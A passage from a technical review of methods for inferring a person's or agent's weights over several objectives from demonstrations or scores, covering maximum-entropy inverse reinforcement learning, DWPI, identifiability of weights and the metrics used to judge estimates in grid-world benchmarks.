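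The learner next faces a task that returns only a single score, calculated with weights it can't see. There is no demonstrator. The learner tries out weights and finds which ones make its own agent score well:

1. Assume that the weights come from a bell-shaped distribution, cut off so that no weight is negative, with unknown means $m_1,\dots,m_k$ that add up to 1 and a fixed spread.
2. Draw weight vectors from the distribution and let the trained agent act on them, without changing the agent.
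3. Record the scores.
4. Shift the means towards weights that led to high scores, by a combination of gradient steps and random search.

The search looks for the means that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\left[\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi(\mathbf{w})}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]\right]$$

where $\pi(\mathbf{w})$ is the agent's policy under weights $\mathbf{w}$, $\tau$ is a run of that policy and $r_t$ is the score at step $t$. If the learner could also see the separate totals behind each score, it wouldn't need to search. The main road scores −1.00 for ten time steps and nothing else, so the weight on time is 0.1. The short cut's score of −0.88 then gives the other two weights, because all three add up to 1.

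Yang and colleagues tested the search with hidden scores that counted a single objective. One test world was a branching tree whose 64 fruits contained different amounts of six nutrients. After 15 episodes, the search put a weight of 0.96 on protein when only protein counted, and 0.75 on minerals when only minerals counted. In five versions of the video game *Super Mario Bros.*, with 100 episodes each, the search gave the largest weight to the correct objective in only three. It gave the largest weight to avoiding deaths when only time counted, and to collecting coins when only defeating enemies counted. The search favours any weights that lead to high-scoring play, even if they differ from the weights behind the score.

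Lu and colleagues list this method among those that ask the user no questions but can't cope with imperfect demonstrations. The comparison is misleading because the method uses no demonstrations. It needs to act in the task and receive a score each time, which it can't do with a recording.

### Treat choices as probabilities

A person who usually takes the best route but sometimes takes another would defeat a learner that expects every choice to be optimal. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, treats better runs as more likely instead of certain. If the world has no chance events, the probability of a run $\tau$ with totals $\mathbf{r}(\tau)$ is

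$$P(\tau\mid\mathbf{w})=\frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{r}(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'}e^{\beta\,\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{r}(\tau')}}$$

where the sum covers every possible run. The number $\beta$ sets how consistently the demonstrator picks the best run. At zero, all runs are equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the best run becomes nearly certain. Many versions leave $\beta$ out and let the weights themselves grow or shrink, which has the same effect.

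The learner looks for the weights that make the recorded runs most probable. It does so by following the gradient of the average log-probability, which tells it how to change each weight:

$$\beta\left(\bar{\mathbf{r}}_{\text{observed}}-\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{r}(\tau)\mid\mathbf{w}\right]\right)$$

The first term in the brackets is the demonstrator's average totals, often called feature counts, and the second is the model's expected totals under the current weights. For example, with weights of (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) and $\beta = 10$, the model gives the short cut a probability of 6%, the side street 9% and the main road 85%. The expected totals are (−9.66, −0.21, −0.01). Subtracting them from the short cut's totals gives (3.66, −1.79, −0.09), so the learner should raise the weight on time and lower the other two. This correction is nearly the same as in the multiplicative update, but it compares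 the demonstrator's totals with a probability-weighted average over all three routes instead of with the best route's totals.

If the recording contains only short cuts, the learner infers weights of (1, 0, 0). Those weights make the recording most probable, because a driver who cares only about time is the most likely to take the short cut every day. A recording that includes occasional lapses is more informative. With her true weights and $\beta = 10$, the driver would take the short cut on about 67% of her journeys, the main road on 20% and the side street on 13%. From a recording with those proportions, the learner would recover her weights exactly, given the correct $\beta$. Convex hull value iteration would return no weights for the same recording.

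The learner can't get stuck at a poor local optimum because the log-probability has only one peak, though the peak may be flat. *A proof of convergence of inverse reinforcement learning for multi-objective optimization* (Kitaoka and Eto, 2023) proves that gradient descent converges for this method, with or without moving the weights back into the permitted range after each step. Even when the calculation converges, the weights will be wrong if the demonstrator doesn't choose in the way the model assumes.

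Most of the computation goes into the expected totals, which change whenever the weights do. In a small grid, the learner can calculate them by working backwards through the states. In a large world, it has to estimate them from sampled runs, and may have to train an agent again after each change. *Promptable Behaviors* avoids the retraining by using a policy that takes the weights as an input and returns a probability for each action, so the learner only has to adjust the weights. This method still assumes that the person's preferences are constant and can be expressed as a weighted sum.

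### DWPI: learn the inverse from simulated examples

All the methods so far solve a new problem for each demonstrator, even if they reuse some of the planning. Dynamic weight-based preference inference (DWPI) does nearly all its computation before there is a demonstrator. Lu and colleagues use the simulator to generate behaviour from many different weights, then train a second network on these pairs to infer the weights from the behaviour.

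1. Train an agent that can act on any weight vector. For Convex Deep Sea Treasure, this is a collection of tables with one table per weight vector. For Traffic and Item Gathering, it is a deep Q-network with the weights as an input, adapted from Källström and Heintz. In the treasure world, such a network sometimes failed to learn.
2. Take a weight vector from the permitted range and let the agent play an episode with it.
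3. Add up the reward vectors from the episode. In Traffic this gives five numbers, one per objective.
4. Alter some of the examples to imitate an imperfect demonstrator, and store each list of totals with the weights that produced it.
5. Train the inference network on these pairs. It takes the totals as input and passes them through three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units. Its output is one weight per objective, and training reduces the squared difference between this output and the stored weights.
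6. To infer a new demonstrator's weights, average the totals from the demonstrations and run them through the network once.

The inference network is small, with five inputs, five outputs and fewer than 7,000 adjustable numbers, and it trains in seconds. *Preference Inference from Demonstration in Multi-objective Multi-agent Decision Making* (Lu, 2023), a short summary of the method, reports running the experiments on a laptop processor. The network's outputs don't have to add up to 1. One of the 2023 estimates for Traffic adds up to 1.03, more than rounding can explain, but rescaling would fix that without changing any choice.

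When many weight vectors lead to the same totals, a network trained with squared error learns to return their mean, because that output has the smallest average error. For example, in Convex Deep Sea Treasure, any treasure weight from 0.51 to 1.00 leads to the richest treasure, and the network estimated 0.75, almost exactly the midpoint. If the training weights had been concentrated near 0.95, the network would have estimated a weight near 0.95 from the same demonstration. The choice of training weights therefore acts as an assumption about which preferences are common.

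For the driver's short cut, a network trained on evenly spread weights and error-free journeys should return about (0.45, 0.22, 0.33). This estimate can be compared with those from the other methods that use demonstrations.

| Method | Weights inferred from the short cut alone (time, rules, collisions) |
|---|---|
| Multiplicative update, starting at (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | (0.18, 0.23, 0.60) |
| Convex hull value iteration | 65% of all weight vectors |
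| Maximum entropy, with $\beta = 10$ | (1, 0, 0) |
| DWPI, with evenly spread training weights | (0.45, 0.22, 0.33) |
| True weights | (0.10, 0.10, 0.80) |

An agent using any of the three single answers would take the short cut, as the driver does. At the second yard, the driver keeps to the road, but an agent using the maximum-entropy or DWPI weights would drive across. The multiplicative update gives the right route there only because of its starting guess. If it had started from (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), it would have stopped immediately, with weights that lead an agent across both yards.

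Lu and colleagues offer a proof that a network can recover the true weights from the totals. It relies on the universal approximation theorem, under which a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range as closely as desired. But the theorem doesn't show that a function from totals to true weights exists, and none can exist where several weight vectors produce the same totals.

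The totals also leave out where the agent went. Lu and colleagues trained a second version on the number of times the agent visited each position, which can differ between two routes with the same totals. This version doesn't need reward data when it infers the weights, but it works for only one map.

DWPI shifts computation from inference to training, which can require a lot of it. In the treasure world, weights in steps of 0.01 give 101 vectors. The same spacing would give 4.6 million vectors for the five weights in Traffic and 97 million for the six in Item Gathering, if no weight is negative. In practice, the agent and the inference network have to learn from a small share of these vectors and generalise to the rest. Inference takes a single pass through the network, regardless of the number of objectives.

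### How DWPI imitates imperfect demonstrators

In 2023, Lu and colleagues added extra time steps to the agent's totals in 75% of the training examples. The short cut's time total of −6 would become −7 or −8, while its breaches and collisions stayed the same. They reasoned that people may know where they want to go without knowing the quickest way there. That is plausible, but the method represents only one kind of mistake. A careless driver may also break rules or hit things by accident, and this training would not teach the network to discount such errors.

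The 2024 version lets the mistakes affect every objective. Once the agent has learned an estimate $Q$ of the utility that will follow each action, it keeps the $N$ actions with the highest estimates, sets the estimates of the others to minus infinity, and picks at random among those that remain, with better actions meant to be more likely. Lu and colleagues wanted the second-best or third-best action to appear from time to time, instead of the arbitrary actions that random noise would produce. They print the probability of action $a_i$ as

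$$p(a_i)=\frac{e^{-\beta Q^{+}(a_i)}}{\sum_j e^{-\beta Q^{+}(a_j)}}$$

where $Q^{+}$ is the estimate after the removal of the worst actions.

The minus sign in the exponent contradicts the description. Suppose the three remaining actions have estimates of 10, 9 and 5, and $\beta$ is 1. Without the minus sign, their probabilities are 73%, 27% and 0.5%, which is the intended pattern. With it, the worst of the three would be chosen 98% of the time, even ignoring the removed actions. The terms for the removed actions would be infinite, because minus infinity is multiplied by a negative number. The formula works as described only if the exponent is $+\beta Q^{+}$ or $\beta$ is negative. Lu and colleagues have released their code, and the sign used there determines how their imperfect demonstrations were generated.

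Half of the 2024 training set consisted of these imperfect demonstrations and the other half of optimal ones, with each demonstration repeated 50 times. The test demonstrations had the same mixture for every weight vector, so the network was tested on the kind of mistakes it had seen in training. Success shows that it can allow for a known pattern of mistakes, but a person's mistakes might follow a different pattern.

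### What the experimenter has to supply

Every method needs the list of objectives in advance. If the driver also dislikes left turns but the list omits them, the learner will attribute her detours to how much she cares about time, rules or collisions. The methods differ in what else they require.

| Method | Evidence about the person | Access to the world | Possible weights | Assumed decision rule |
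|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection method and MWAL | Average totals | Simulator for training agents | Range to search; MWAL can't change a weight's sign | Always the best policy |
| Convex hull value iteration | Each action and the situation in which it occurred | Values of every action for all weights | Any weighted sum | Every action is optimal |
| Hidden-preference search | Scores for the learner's own runs | Simulator, then the scored task itself | Bell-shaped distribution with a fixed spread | None, as there is no demonstrator |
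| Maximum entropy | Recorded runs or their average totals | Model of the world or simulator | Any, unless the experimenter sets limits | Better runs are exponentially more likely |
| DWPI | Average totals or visit counts | Simulator for training the agent and producing examples | Range and frequency of the training weights | Same choices and mistakes as the training agent |

DWPI doesn't use the simulator when it infers a new demonstrator's weights, but its inferences still depend on the simulator because the network has learned how one particular world responds to an agent's actions. If traffic is heavier in the recording than in the simulator, a cautious driver will have more collisions than the cautious agents in the training set, and the network may infer that she cares less about collisions than she does.

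## Which weights can behaviour reveal at all?

A demonstrator that always takes the best option gives an observer inequalities between weights, not the weights themselves. Suppose it follows a policy $\pi$ with expected totals $\mathbf{R}_\pi$ when another policy $\sigma$ would have given it $\mathbf{R}_\sigma$. The utility of $\pi$ must then be at least as high:

$$\mathbf{w}^{\top}(\mathbf{R}_\pi-\mathbf{R}_\sigma)\ge 0$$

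Every alternative policy adds an inequality of this kind. The weight vectors that satisfy all of them form the equivalence region of $\pi$, the set of weights for which $\pi$ is optimal. Watching the demonstrator again in the same world repeats the same inequalities, so optimal behaviour there cannot narrow the weights beyond this region.

The inequalities are linear, so each region has flat sides and is convex, and the average of any two weight vectors in a region is also in that region. This property explains much of DWPI's success.

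### Corner weights and equivalent policies

In their 2024 paper, Lu and colleagues describe the regions by their corner weights, a concept they take from earlier work by Roijers. Imagine plotting, above every weight vector, the highest utility that any policy can reach. The result is a surface made of flat pieces, one for each region, and the corner weights are the points where its edges meet. Formally, they are the vertices of

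$$P=\{(\mathbf{w},v):\ \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{R}_\pi\le v\ \text{for every policy }\pi,\ \textstyle\sum_i w_i=1,\ w_i\ge 0\}$$

where $v$ is a number at least as high as the utility of every policy.

For the driver with three routes, $P$ has five vertices. Three put all the weight on a single objective. The other two are (0.33, 0.67, 0) and (0.02, 0, 0.98), in the order time, rules, collisions. The line between these two separates the weights that favour the short cut from those that favour the main road. The side street has no region because it is never the best route. With only two objectives, as in Deep Sea Treasure, each boundary is a single number.

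Lu and colleagues call two policies equivalent if their demonstrations don't differ on some chosen measure, such as the squared difference between summed rewards. They count an inferred weight vector as correct if it lies in the same region as the true one. Their definition links each region to the policies that are best at a corner weight. This needs a small correction, because policies from different regions are equally good there. At (0.33, 0.67, 0), for example, the short cut and the main road have the same utility but different totals, so they aren't equivalent. Using a weight vector from inside the region avoids the problem.

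For imperfect demonstrators, Lu and colleagues relax the definition to δ-equivalence, which allows a difference of up to δ. They require δ to be small enough that an imperfect policy can't be mistaken for one from another region, but such a δ doesn't always exist. For example, the ninth treasure is worth 122, and the tenth is worth 124 and lies two steps further away. A submarine that wastes two steps on its way to the ninth has a squared difference of 4 from a perfect trip to either treasure, entirely in time for the ninth and entirely in treasure for the tenth. Any δ therefore accepts both matches or neither. DWPI can still separate the two cases because its network receives the time and treasure totals as separate inputs.

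### What the detour in Traffic reveals

The earlier route calculation for Traffic began with the weights. An observer has to work in the other direction. Suppose the observer sees a demonstrator that always goes round the road, with the average totals that Källström and Heintz recorded for Always Safe. Compared with the Always Fast record, this detour takes 14.4 more time steps but avoids 6.05 steps on the road and 2.14 collisions. Compared with Fast and Safe, it takes 7.7 more time steps and avoids 6.63 steps on the road and 0.44 collisions. Ignoring discounting, and writing every penalty weight as a positive number, the observer can conclude that

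$$14.4\,w_{\text{time}}\le 6.05\,w_{\text{road}}+2.14\,w_{\text{collision}}$$

$$7.7\,w_{\text{time}}\le 6.63\,w_{\text{road}}+0.44\,w_{\text{collision}}$$

The comparison with the Slow and Safe record adds nothing, because any weights that satisfy the second inequality satisfy that one too.

These conditions are weak, and about 38% of all possible combinations of the three weights satisfy both inequalities. If collisions have no weight, the detour is still the best of the four records as long as a step on the road counts for at least 2.4 time steps. If the road has no weight, a collision has to count for at least 17.5 time steps for the detour to be best. Neither exchange rate has an upper limit.

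Better crossing policies than those recorded might rule out some of these combinations, but they couldn't reveal the collision weight. Every route takes at least 14 steps, so crossing saves at most 14.6 steps. A demonstrator that counts one step on the road as heavily as 15 time steps will therefore never cross, whatever weight it gives to collisions.

Several quantities therefore stay open after any number of such detours:

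- **Overall scale.** Doubling every weight changes no choice. The convention that weights add up to 1 picks a scale, but it is not evidence about the demonstrator.
- **The item weight.** The demonstrator always collects both items, so they contribute the same amount to every route. Even an agent that gives items no weight would collect them, because doing so ends the episode early and saves time.
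- **The wall weight.** An optimal agent never walks into a wall, so the size of the penalty makes no difference to its totals.
- **The collision weight.** An agent that stays off the road has no collisions, and a large enough road weight explains its route without any help from the collision weight.

The detour is the best of the four recorded policies under each of the following weight vectors.

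| Description | Time | Item | Road | Collision | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe, 2023 list | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| No weight on items | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| No weight on collisions | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Most of the weight on walls | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

The item weight affects the other weights through rescaling. Removing it nearly doubles the collision weight, from 0.44 to 0.80, although the exchange rate between collisions and time stays the same. Exchange rates are therefore a better guide to what the behaviour reveals than the rescaled weights.

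The Slow and Safe weights, which put no penalty on the road, also satisfy both inequalities. An observer who sees only detours can't tell whether the demonstrator is avoiding breaking the rule or only avoiding the cars.

### The midpoints in Deep Sea Treasure

Because the limits of every region in Deep Sea Treasure are known, we can see how a learner chooses among weights that behaviour cannot distinguish. In 2023, Lu and colleagues reported these estimates for perfect trips to the last three treasures, which have the widest regions.

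| Region (weight on treasure) | Midpoint | DWPI | Projection method | MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21–0.33 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 0.34–0.50 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 0.51–1.00 | 0.755 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.67 |

All nine estimates fall in the right region, but only DWPI's are consistently near the middle. Across all ten treasures, its estimates for perfect trips lie within 0.01 of the midpoint. The two search methods stop at the first weights they find that reproduce the behaviour, so their estimates are more scattered.

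The midpoints follow from DWPI's squared-error training, which favours the mean of the weights that lead to the same totals. If the network gives the answer $c$ for a whole region, its average squared error there is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w_i-c)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w_i-\bar{w})^2+(\bar{w}-c)^2$$

where $w_1,\dots,w_n$ are the training weights in the region and $\bar{w}$ is their mean. The first term on the right doesn't depend on $c$, so the error is smallest when $c=\bar{w}$. If the training weights are evenly spaced, their mean is the midpoint.

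The observer can therefore infer from an estimate of 0.75 that the true weight is between 0.51 and 1.00, and that the experimenter spread the training weights evenly over that range. Demonstrators in this range have very different priorities. One unit of treasure is worth about one time step at 0.51 and three at 0.75, and time doesn't matter at 1.00. They all go to the richest treasure, so DWPI gives them the same estimate and gets a perfect score.

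The midpoint is a reasonable choice when a program requires a single weight vector and there is no reason to favour any part of the region. But DWPI returns it without the region's width, so a user can't see that the 0.42 is accurate to within 0.08 and the 0.75 only to within 0.25.

### What the correctness proof establishes

The proof in the 2024 paper applies the universal approximation theorem to a function from total rewards to weights, but no function can return the true weights when several weight vectors produce the same totals. In steps of 0.01, the fifty treasure weights from 0.51 to 1.00 all lead to the tenth treasure and the same totals. A network of any size gives a single answer for those totals, which will be wrong by at least 0.245 for at least one of the weights 0.51 and 1.00.

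Lu and colleagues also argue that the mapping from weights to demonstrations is reversible, because imitation learning can recover a policy from demonstrations. But many weight vectors lead to the same policy, so recovering the policy doesn't reveal which weights produced it. Lu and colleagues assume that preferences and the environment alone determine a near-optimal demonstrator's average rewards. Under that assumption, the same weights always produce the same average totals, but different weights could produce those totals too.

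A weaker version of the proof works for optimal demonstrations in a world like Deep Sea Treasure. It uses a function that maps each list of totals to one representative weight vector from the region that produced it. The mean of the training weights in a region can be the representative, because regions are convex and so contain the mean. There are only ten lists of totals, so a continuous function can pass through all of them, and the universal approximation theorem applies. A network can therefore return weights with the right policy, which is how Lu and colleagues define a correct inference. They acknowledge that the inferred vector may differ from the true one. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a network.

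Even the weaker version can fail when different regions produce the same totals. In the 2023 version of DWPI, each training example comes from a single episode. If a Slow and Safe agent meets heavy traffic and goes round the road, its totals can match those of an Always Safe agent. For such totals, the network learns to return the mean of weights from several regions, which may lie in a region that contains none of them. In the treasure world, for example, the mean of 0.18 and 0.42 is 0.30, and an agent with that weight chooses a different treasure from an agent with either original weight.

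### Where could 0.44 come from?

The detour is compatible with any collision weight, including zero. Yet when Lu and colleagues gave their network optimal Always Safe demonstrations in 2023, it estimated the collision weight as 0.44, which matches the true value to two decimals. Its estimate of the trade-off between collisions and time was much less accurate, because it gave time a weight of 0.04 instead of 0.01. That makes a collision as bad as 11 time steps instead of 44.

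Here too, the network should return the mean of the training weights that lead to the observed behaviour. The two Traffic inequalities show which weights lead to the detour, so they give an approximate mean for each training range.

| Source of the weights | Time | Item | Road | Collision | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean if training covered all positive weights evenly | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
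| Mean if training covered the 2019 range evenly, with a wall weight of 1 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Mean if training used only Always Safe and Slow and Safe, equally often | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| DWPI estimate | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| True weights | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.01 |

Neither of the two broad ranges gives a collision weight near 0.44. Training weights concentrated around the test profiles would explain that estimate better. They would also explain why the road weight of 0.04 is about halfway between its values in the two safe profiles, but not why the time and wall weights are too high.

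The agent's mistakes are another possible explanation. The 2019 Always Safe agent still spent 0.02 steps per episode on the road. If such mistakes become rarer as the collision penalty grows, a network could use their frequency to estimate the penalty. The network would then have learned a quirk of one trained agent, which might not appear in another agent or a person.

Neither paper gives the range or spacing of the training weights for Traffic. The 2023 paper refers only to a "preference space". The 2024 paper mentions a fine-grained subset of that space and gives a spacing (0.01) only for the treasure world. The settings in the released code would show whether the training weights clustered around the four profiles. Retraining the network with collision weights capped at, say, 0.2 would test the explanation directly. If the estimate for the same detour fell, that would indicate that the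 0.44 came from the training range.

Until someone does this, the match at 0.44 is poor evidence that DWPI can measure how much a demonstrator cares about collisions. Inferring the road weight in Always Fast or the time weight in Fast and Safe would be a fairer test, since changing either weight can change the route.

### The general theory of identifiability

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would determine it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that a reward function is often only partially identifiable, because several reward functions fit even unlimited data equally well. They work out what this ambiguity is for several kinds of evidence, including expert demonstrations and comparisons between runs.

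*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) puts the idea in a simple form. Let $f$ be the rule that turns a reward function into the policy that the learner observes. If $f$ turns two reward functions, $R_1$ and $R_2$, into the same policy, a learner that relies on $f$ can't distinguish them:

$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)$$

In preference inference, each weight vector defines a reward function, and $f$ is usually defined to return the best policy for that reward. Each group of indistinguishable weights is then an equivalence region. A different $f$, such as one in which the demonstrator sometimes errs, gives different groups.

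Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the estimate is for. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a unique answer is often unnecessary, because all the plausible reward functions may lead to the same outcome in a given application. The plausible short-cut weights all lead to the same outcome at the driver's first yard, but not at the second.

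Preference inference has fewer unknowns than the general problem of inferring a reward function, because the objectives are known and only their weights must be inferred. In the 8 by 8 grid, a separate reward for each position and action would mean 320 unknown numbers, even ignoring the cars, while five weights that add up to 1 have only four unknowns.

In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026), the learner isn't told the objectives and has to infer the scores on each one from a person's comparisons between pairs of runs. The person can answer that one run is better, that the two are equally good, or that she can't compare them because each is better in a different respect. In their model, the chance of each answer depends on the sum of the differences in score and on how widely those differences vary across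 objectives. Swapping two objectives changes neither quantity, so the learner can't tell from the answers which of its learned scores stands for speed and which for safety. This problem doesn't arise in Traffic, where the world labels every event.

### What narrows the set

To narrow a region, the observer needs to see choices that involve different trade-offs. One way is to change the layout. In the driver's case, the second yard reduced the share of possible weight vectors from 65% to 17%. A comparison can do the same work without a new layout. If the driver says that she prefers the main road to the side street, this implies

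$$w_{\text{time}}\le w_{\text{rules}}+0.05\,w_{\text{collisions}}$$

which is exactly the condition that the second yard revealed. Watching her drive could never have provided this comparison at the first yard, because an optimal driver picks the best of the three routes and gives no sign of how she ranks the other two.

Random traffic varies the trade-off without any effort from the experimenter. The illustrative crossing saves 8 time steps. If the observer knows that the demonstrator gives the road no weight, then seeing it cross when the expected number of collisions is 0.10 shows that a collision counts for at most 80 time steps, and seeing it go round when the expected number is 0.20 shows that a collision counts for at least 40. The true Slow and Safe value of 50 lies between these limits, and more observations at intermediate risks would narrow the range. To use this evidence, a learner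 has to know what the traffic was like at each decision. DWPI loses much of this information because it adds up the rewards of each episode and averages over many episodes.

Traffic alone can't reveal the weights of an agent that never crosses. With the 2019 Always Safe weights, the illustrative crossing incurs a penalty of 55, while the time penalty for a whole episode is only 50. No detour that fits into an episode would be long enough to make the agent cross for the sake of time. The experimenter could block the way round instead, so that the agent had to cross or give up the second item. Crossing would gain the item and end the episode up to 36 steps early. If the agent crossed, the observer could infer that

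$$w_{\text{item}}+36\,w_{\text{time}}\ge 2\,w_{\text{road}}+0.3\,w_{\text{collision}}$$

and if it refused, the opposite. Unlike the inequalities from the open layout, this one includes the item weight. Several such worlds, with roads of different widths and different numbers of cars, would help to separate the road weight from the collision weight.

Mistakes can be more informative than perfect choices if the observer knows how they arise. Under the maximum-entropy model, the frequencies of any two routes $A$ and $B$ give an equation instead of an inequality:

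$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\beta\,\mathbf{w}^{\top}(\mathbf{R}_A-\mathbf{R}_B)$$

The driver with $\beta=10$ takes the short cut on 67% of her journeys, the main road on 20% and the side street on 13%. From these frequencies, the observer can calculate that the short cut's utility is 0.12 above the main road's and the side street's is 0.04 below it. Solving the two equations gives a time weight of exactly 0.1 and

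$$w_{\text{rules}}+0.05\,w_{\text{collisions}}=0.14$$

The frequencies don't separate the weight on rules from the weight on collisions, because every breach on these routes comes with the same 0.05 expected collisions. This equation gives the true values of 0.1 and 0.8 only under the convention that the weights add up to 1. With a yard that is sometimes empty, the driver's choices would separate the two weights, because crossing it when empty would break the rules without risking a collision.

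The observer also has to know $\beta$. If the observer assumes $\beta = 5$ when the true value is 10, the same frequencies give weights of (0.20, 0.25, 0.55). The time weight doubles because the observer thinks the driver is more error-prone than she is, and so needs larger differences in utility to explain how regularly she chooses the short cut.

Only an agent's mistakes provide evidence about the wall weight in Traffic. Walking into a wall has no advantage over staying in place, so an optimal agent avoids walls in every layout, however small the penalty. An agent that errs according to the maximum-entropy model occasionally walks into walls, but less often when the penalty is larger.

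## How well have learners recovered the known weights?

When Lu and colleagues tested DWPI on perfect demonstrations in 2023, it returned a weight in the right range for all ten treasures. In Traffic, all 20 of its estimated weights were within 0.05 of the true values. In Item Gathering, it estimated a weight of 0.07 on red items for a demonstrator whose true weight was 0.30. The assessment of these results depends on which score is used, and the 2023 and 2024 papers use five different scores between them.

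### What each score can miss

In Deep Sea Treasure, an estimate counts as correct if it falls in the range of weights that lead to the demonstrator's treasure. This score measures whether the estimate reproduces the behaviour in that world, not how far it is from the true weight. It also requires known ranges, so Lu and colleagues couldn't use it in Traffic or Item Gathering.

For those two worlds, the 2023 paper uses the mean squared error between the estimate $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ and the true weights $\mathbf{w}$ of the $k$ objectives:

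$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(\hat{w}_i-w_i)^2$$

An error of 0.03 has the same effect on this score whichever weight it occurs in. But raising a weight from 0.45 to 0.48 hardly changes its ratio to the others, while raising one from 0.01 to 0.04 quadruples that ratio.

The 2023 paper also uses the KL divergence, which treats the two weight vectors as if they were probability distributions:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\log\frac{w_i}{\hat{w}_i}$$

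The published percentages fit the formula when it runs from the true weights to the estimate, though it can also run the other way. In this direction, it responds to ratios but multiplies each by the true weight, so overestimating a small weight has little effect. A zero in the estimate would make the result infinite, so Lu and colleagues replaced zeros with 0.00001. The projection method's estimate for the Cooperative profile has two zeros, and replacing them with 0.001 instead would lower its divergence from 4.2 to 2.1.

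In 2024, Lu and colleagues had an agent act on the inferred weights and on the true ones, then took the squared difference between the summed rewards. They pointed out that two nearly identical weight vectors can lie on opposite sides of a boundary where the best policy changes. A comparison of rewards would reveal such an error even when the mean squared error of the weights is very low. However, their formula counts an extra time step as much as an extra collision, even for a demonstrator that considers a collision 44 times as bad. Objectives with large totals therefore dominate the result. For example, time accounts for 83% of the squared difference between the 2019 Always Safe and Always Fast records.

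Lost utility corrects for this by applying the weights to the totals. In 2023, Lu and colleagues ran a trained agent for 100 episodes with each weight vector and took the absolute difference between the two average utilities. They don't specify which weights they used to score the second set of runs. If they used the true weights, the difference is what a demonstrator would lose by relying on the estimate, but if they used the inferred weights, it can be large even when the behaviour is identical. Taking the absolute difference also counts improvements as errors. For example, the 2019 agent would have gained about 10 under the Slow and Safe weights by always going round the road, so an estimate that made it do so would have an error of about 10.

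None of these scores measures how well the inferred weights work when the options change. To test that, an experimenter has to put an agent with those weights into a different world and judge its behaviour by the true weights. *Learning What Matters Now* (2026) comes close by measuring an agent's performance after an event changes the objectives, but that agent infers weights from its own recent rewards instead of another agent's behaviour. The result of a test in a different world also depends on which world is chosen, since wrong weights may still produce the right behaviour there.

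### One estimate scored in full

The Always Safe estimate from perfect demonstrations in 2023 shows how far the scores can diverge.

| | Time | Item | Road | Collision | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Inferred weights | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Squared error | 0.0009 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0004 |

The mean squared error is about 0.0008, which looks negligible. The KL divergence is 0.048: the road adds 0.073, and the overestimated time and wall weights subtract 0.014 and 0.011. The fourfold error on time therefore makes this score look slightly better.

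The exchange rates are much less accurate. The penalty for a collision equals that for 44 time steps under the known weights but only 11 under the learned ones, and the penalty for a step on the road falls from 9 time steps to 1. An estimate of (0.01, 0.51, 0.09, 0.44, 0.01) would have almost the same squared error, 0.0007, but would preserve all the exchange rates between penalties and so lead to the same routes as the known weights.

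The illustrative crossing from the description of Traffic saves 8 time steps, and adds 2 steps on the road and 0.3 expected collisions. The two weight vectors disagree about it:

- With the true weights, the agent gains 8 × 0.01 = 0.08 and loses 2 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.44 = 0.31, so it should go round.
- With the inferred weights, it gains 8 × 0.04 = 0.32 and loses 2 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.44 = 0.21, so it should cross.

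The agent would lose 0.23 in true utility by crossing, equivalent to 23 wasted time steps. The route figures are invented, so this doesn't prove that the estimate changes behaviour in the real grid. In the 2019 records, agents that crossed spent about six steps per episode on the road. The detour is still the best of the four recorded policies under the inferred weights.

An agent with the inferred weights might still cross when traffic is light. The most direct route saves up to 14.6 time steps, which adds 0.58 under these weights, while six steps on the road subtract 0.24. Crossing is worthwhile if the expected number of collisions is below about 0.8. Under the true weights, the time saved adds 0.15 and the six steps subtract 0.54, so the agent should stay off the road even when it is empty.

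| Score | Result for the Always Safe estimate |
|---|---|
| Correct region | Unknown, because nobody has mapped the regions in Traffic |
| Mean squared error | 0.0008 |
| KL divergence | 0.048 |
| Difference in summed rewards | About 0 if the agent still goes round the road |
| Lost utility | About 0 for the same detour if the true weights score both runs, or 0.86 if each run has its own weights |
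| Behaviour in a changed world | Crosses in the illustrative layout and loses 0.23 |

### The 2023 results

In Deep Sea Treasure, Lu and colleagues tested each method on ten perfect trips, one per treasure, and on ten trips with one or two wasted steps. The table shows how many estimates fell in the right range.

| Method | Perfect trips | Trips with wasted steps |
|---|---|---|
| DWPI | 10 | 10 |
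| Projection method | 8 | 9 |
| MWAL | 9 | 7 |

The paper reports the last result as 80%, but three of the ten estimates are out of range, so it should be 70%. Each test had only ten trips, so DWPI's lead is one to three treasures.

Traffic and Item Gathering have four profiles each. Lu and colleagues report how much lower DWPI's error is than each baseline's.

| Score and demonstrations | Traffic: projection | Traffic: MWAL | Items: projection | Items: MWAL |
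|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, perfect | 90.8% | 99.56% | 98.01% | 99.13% |
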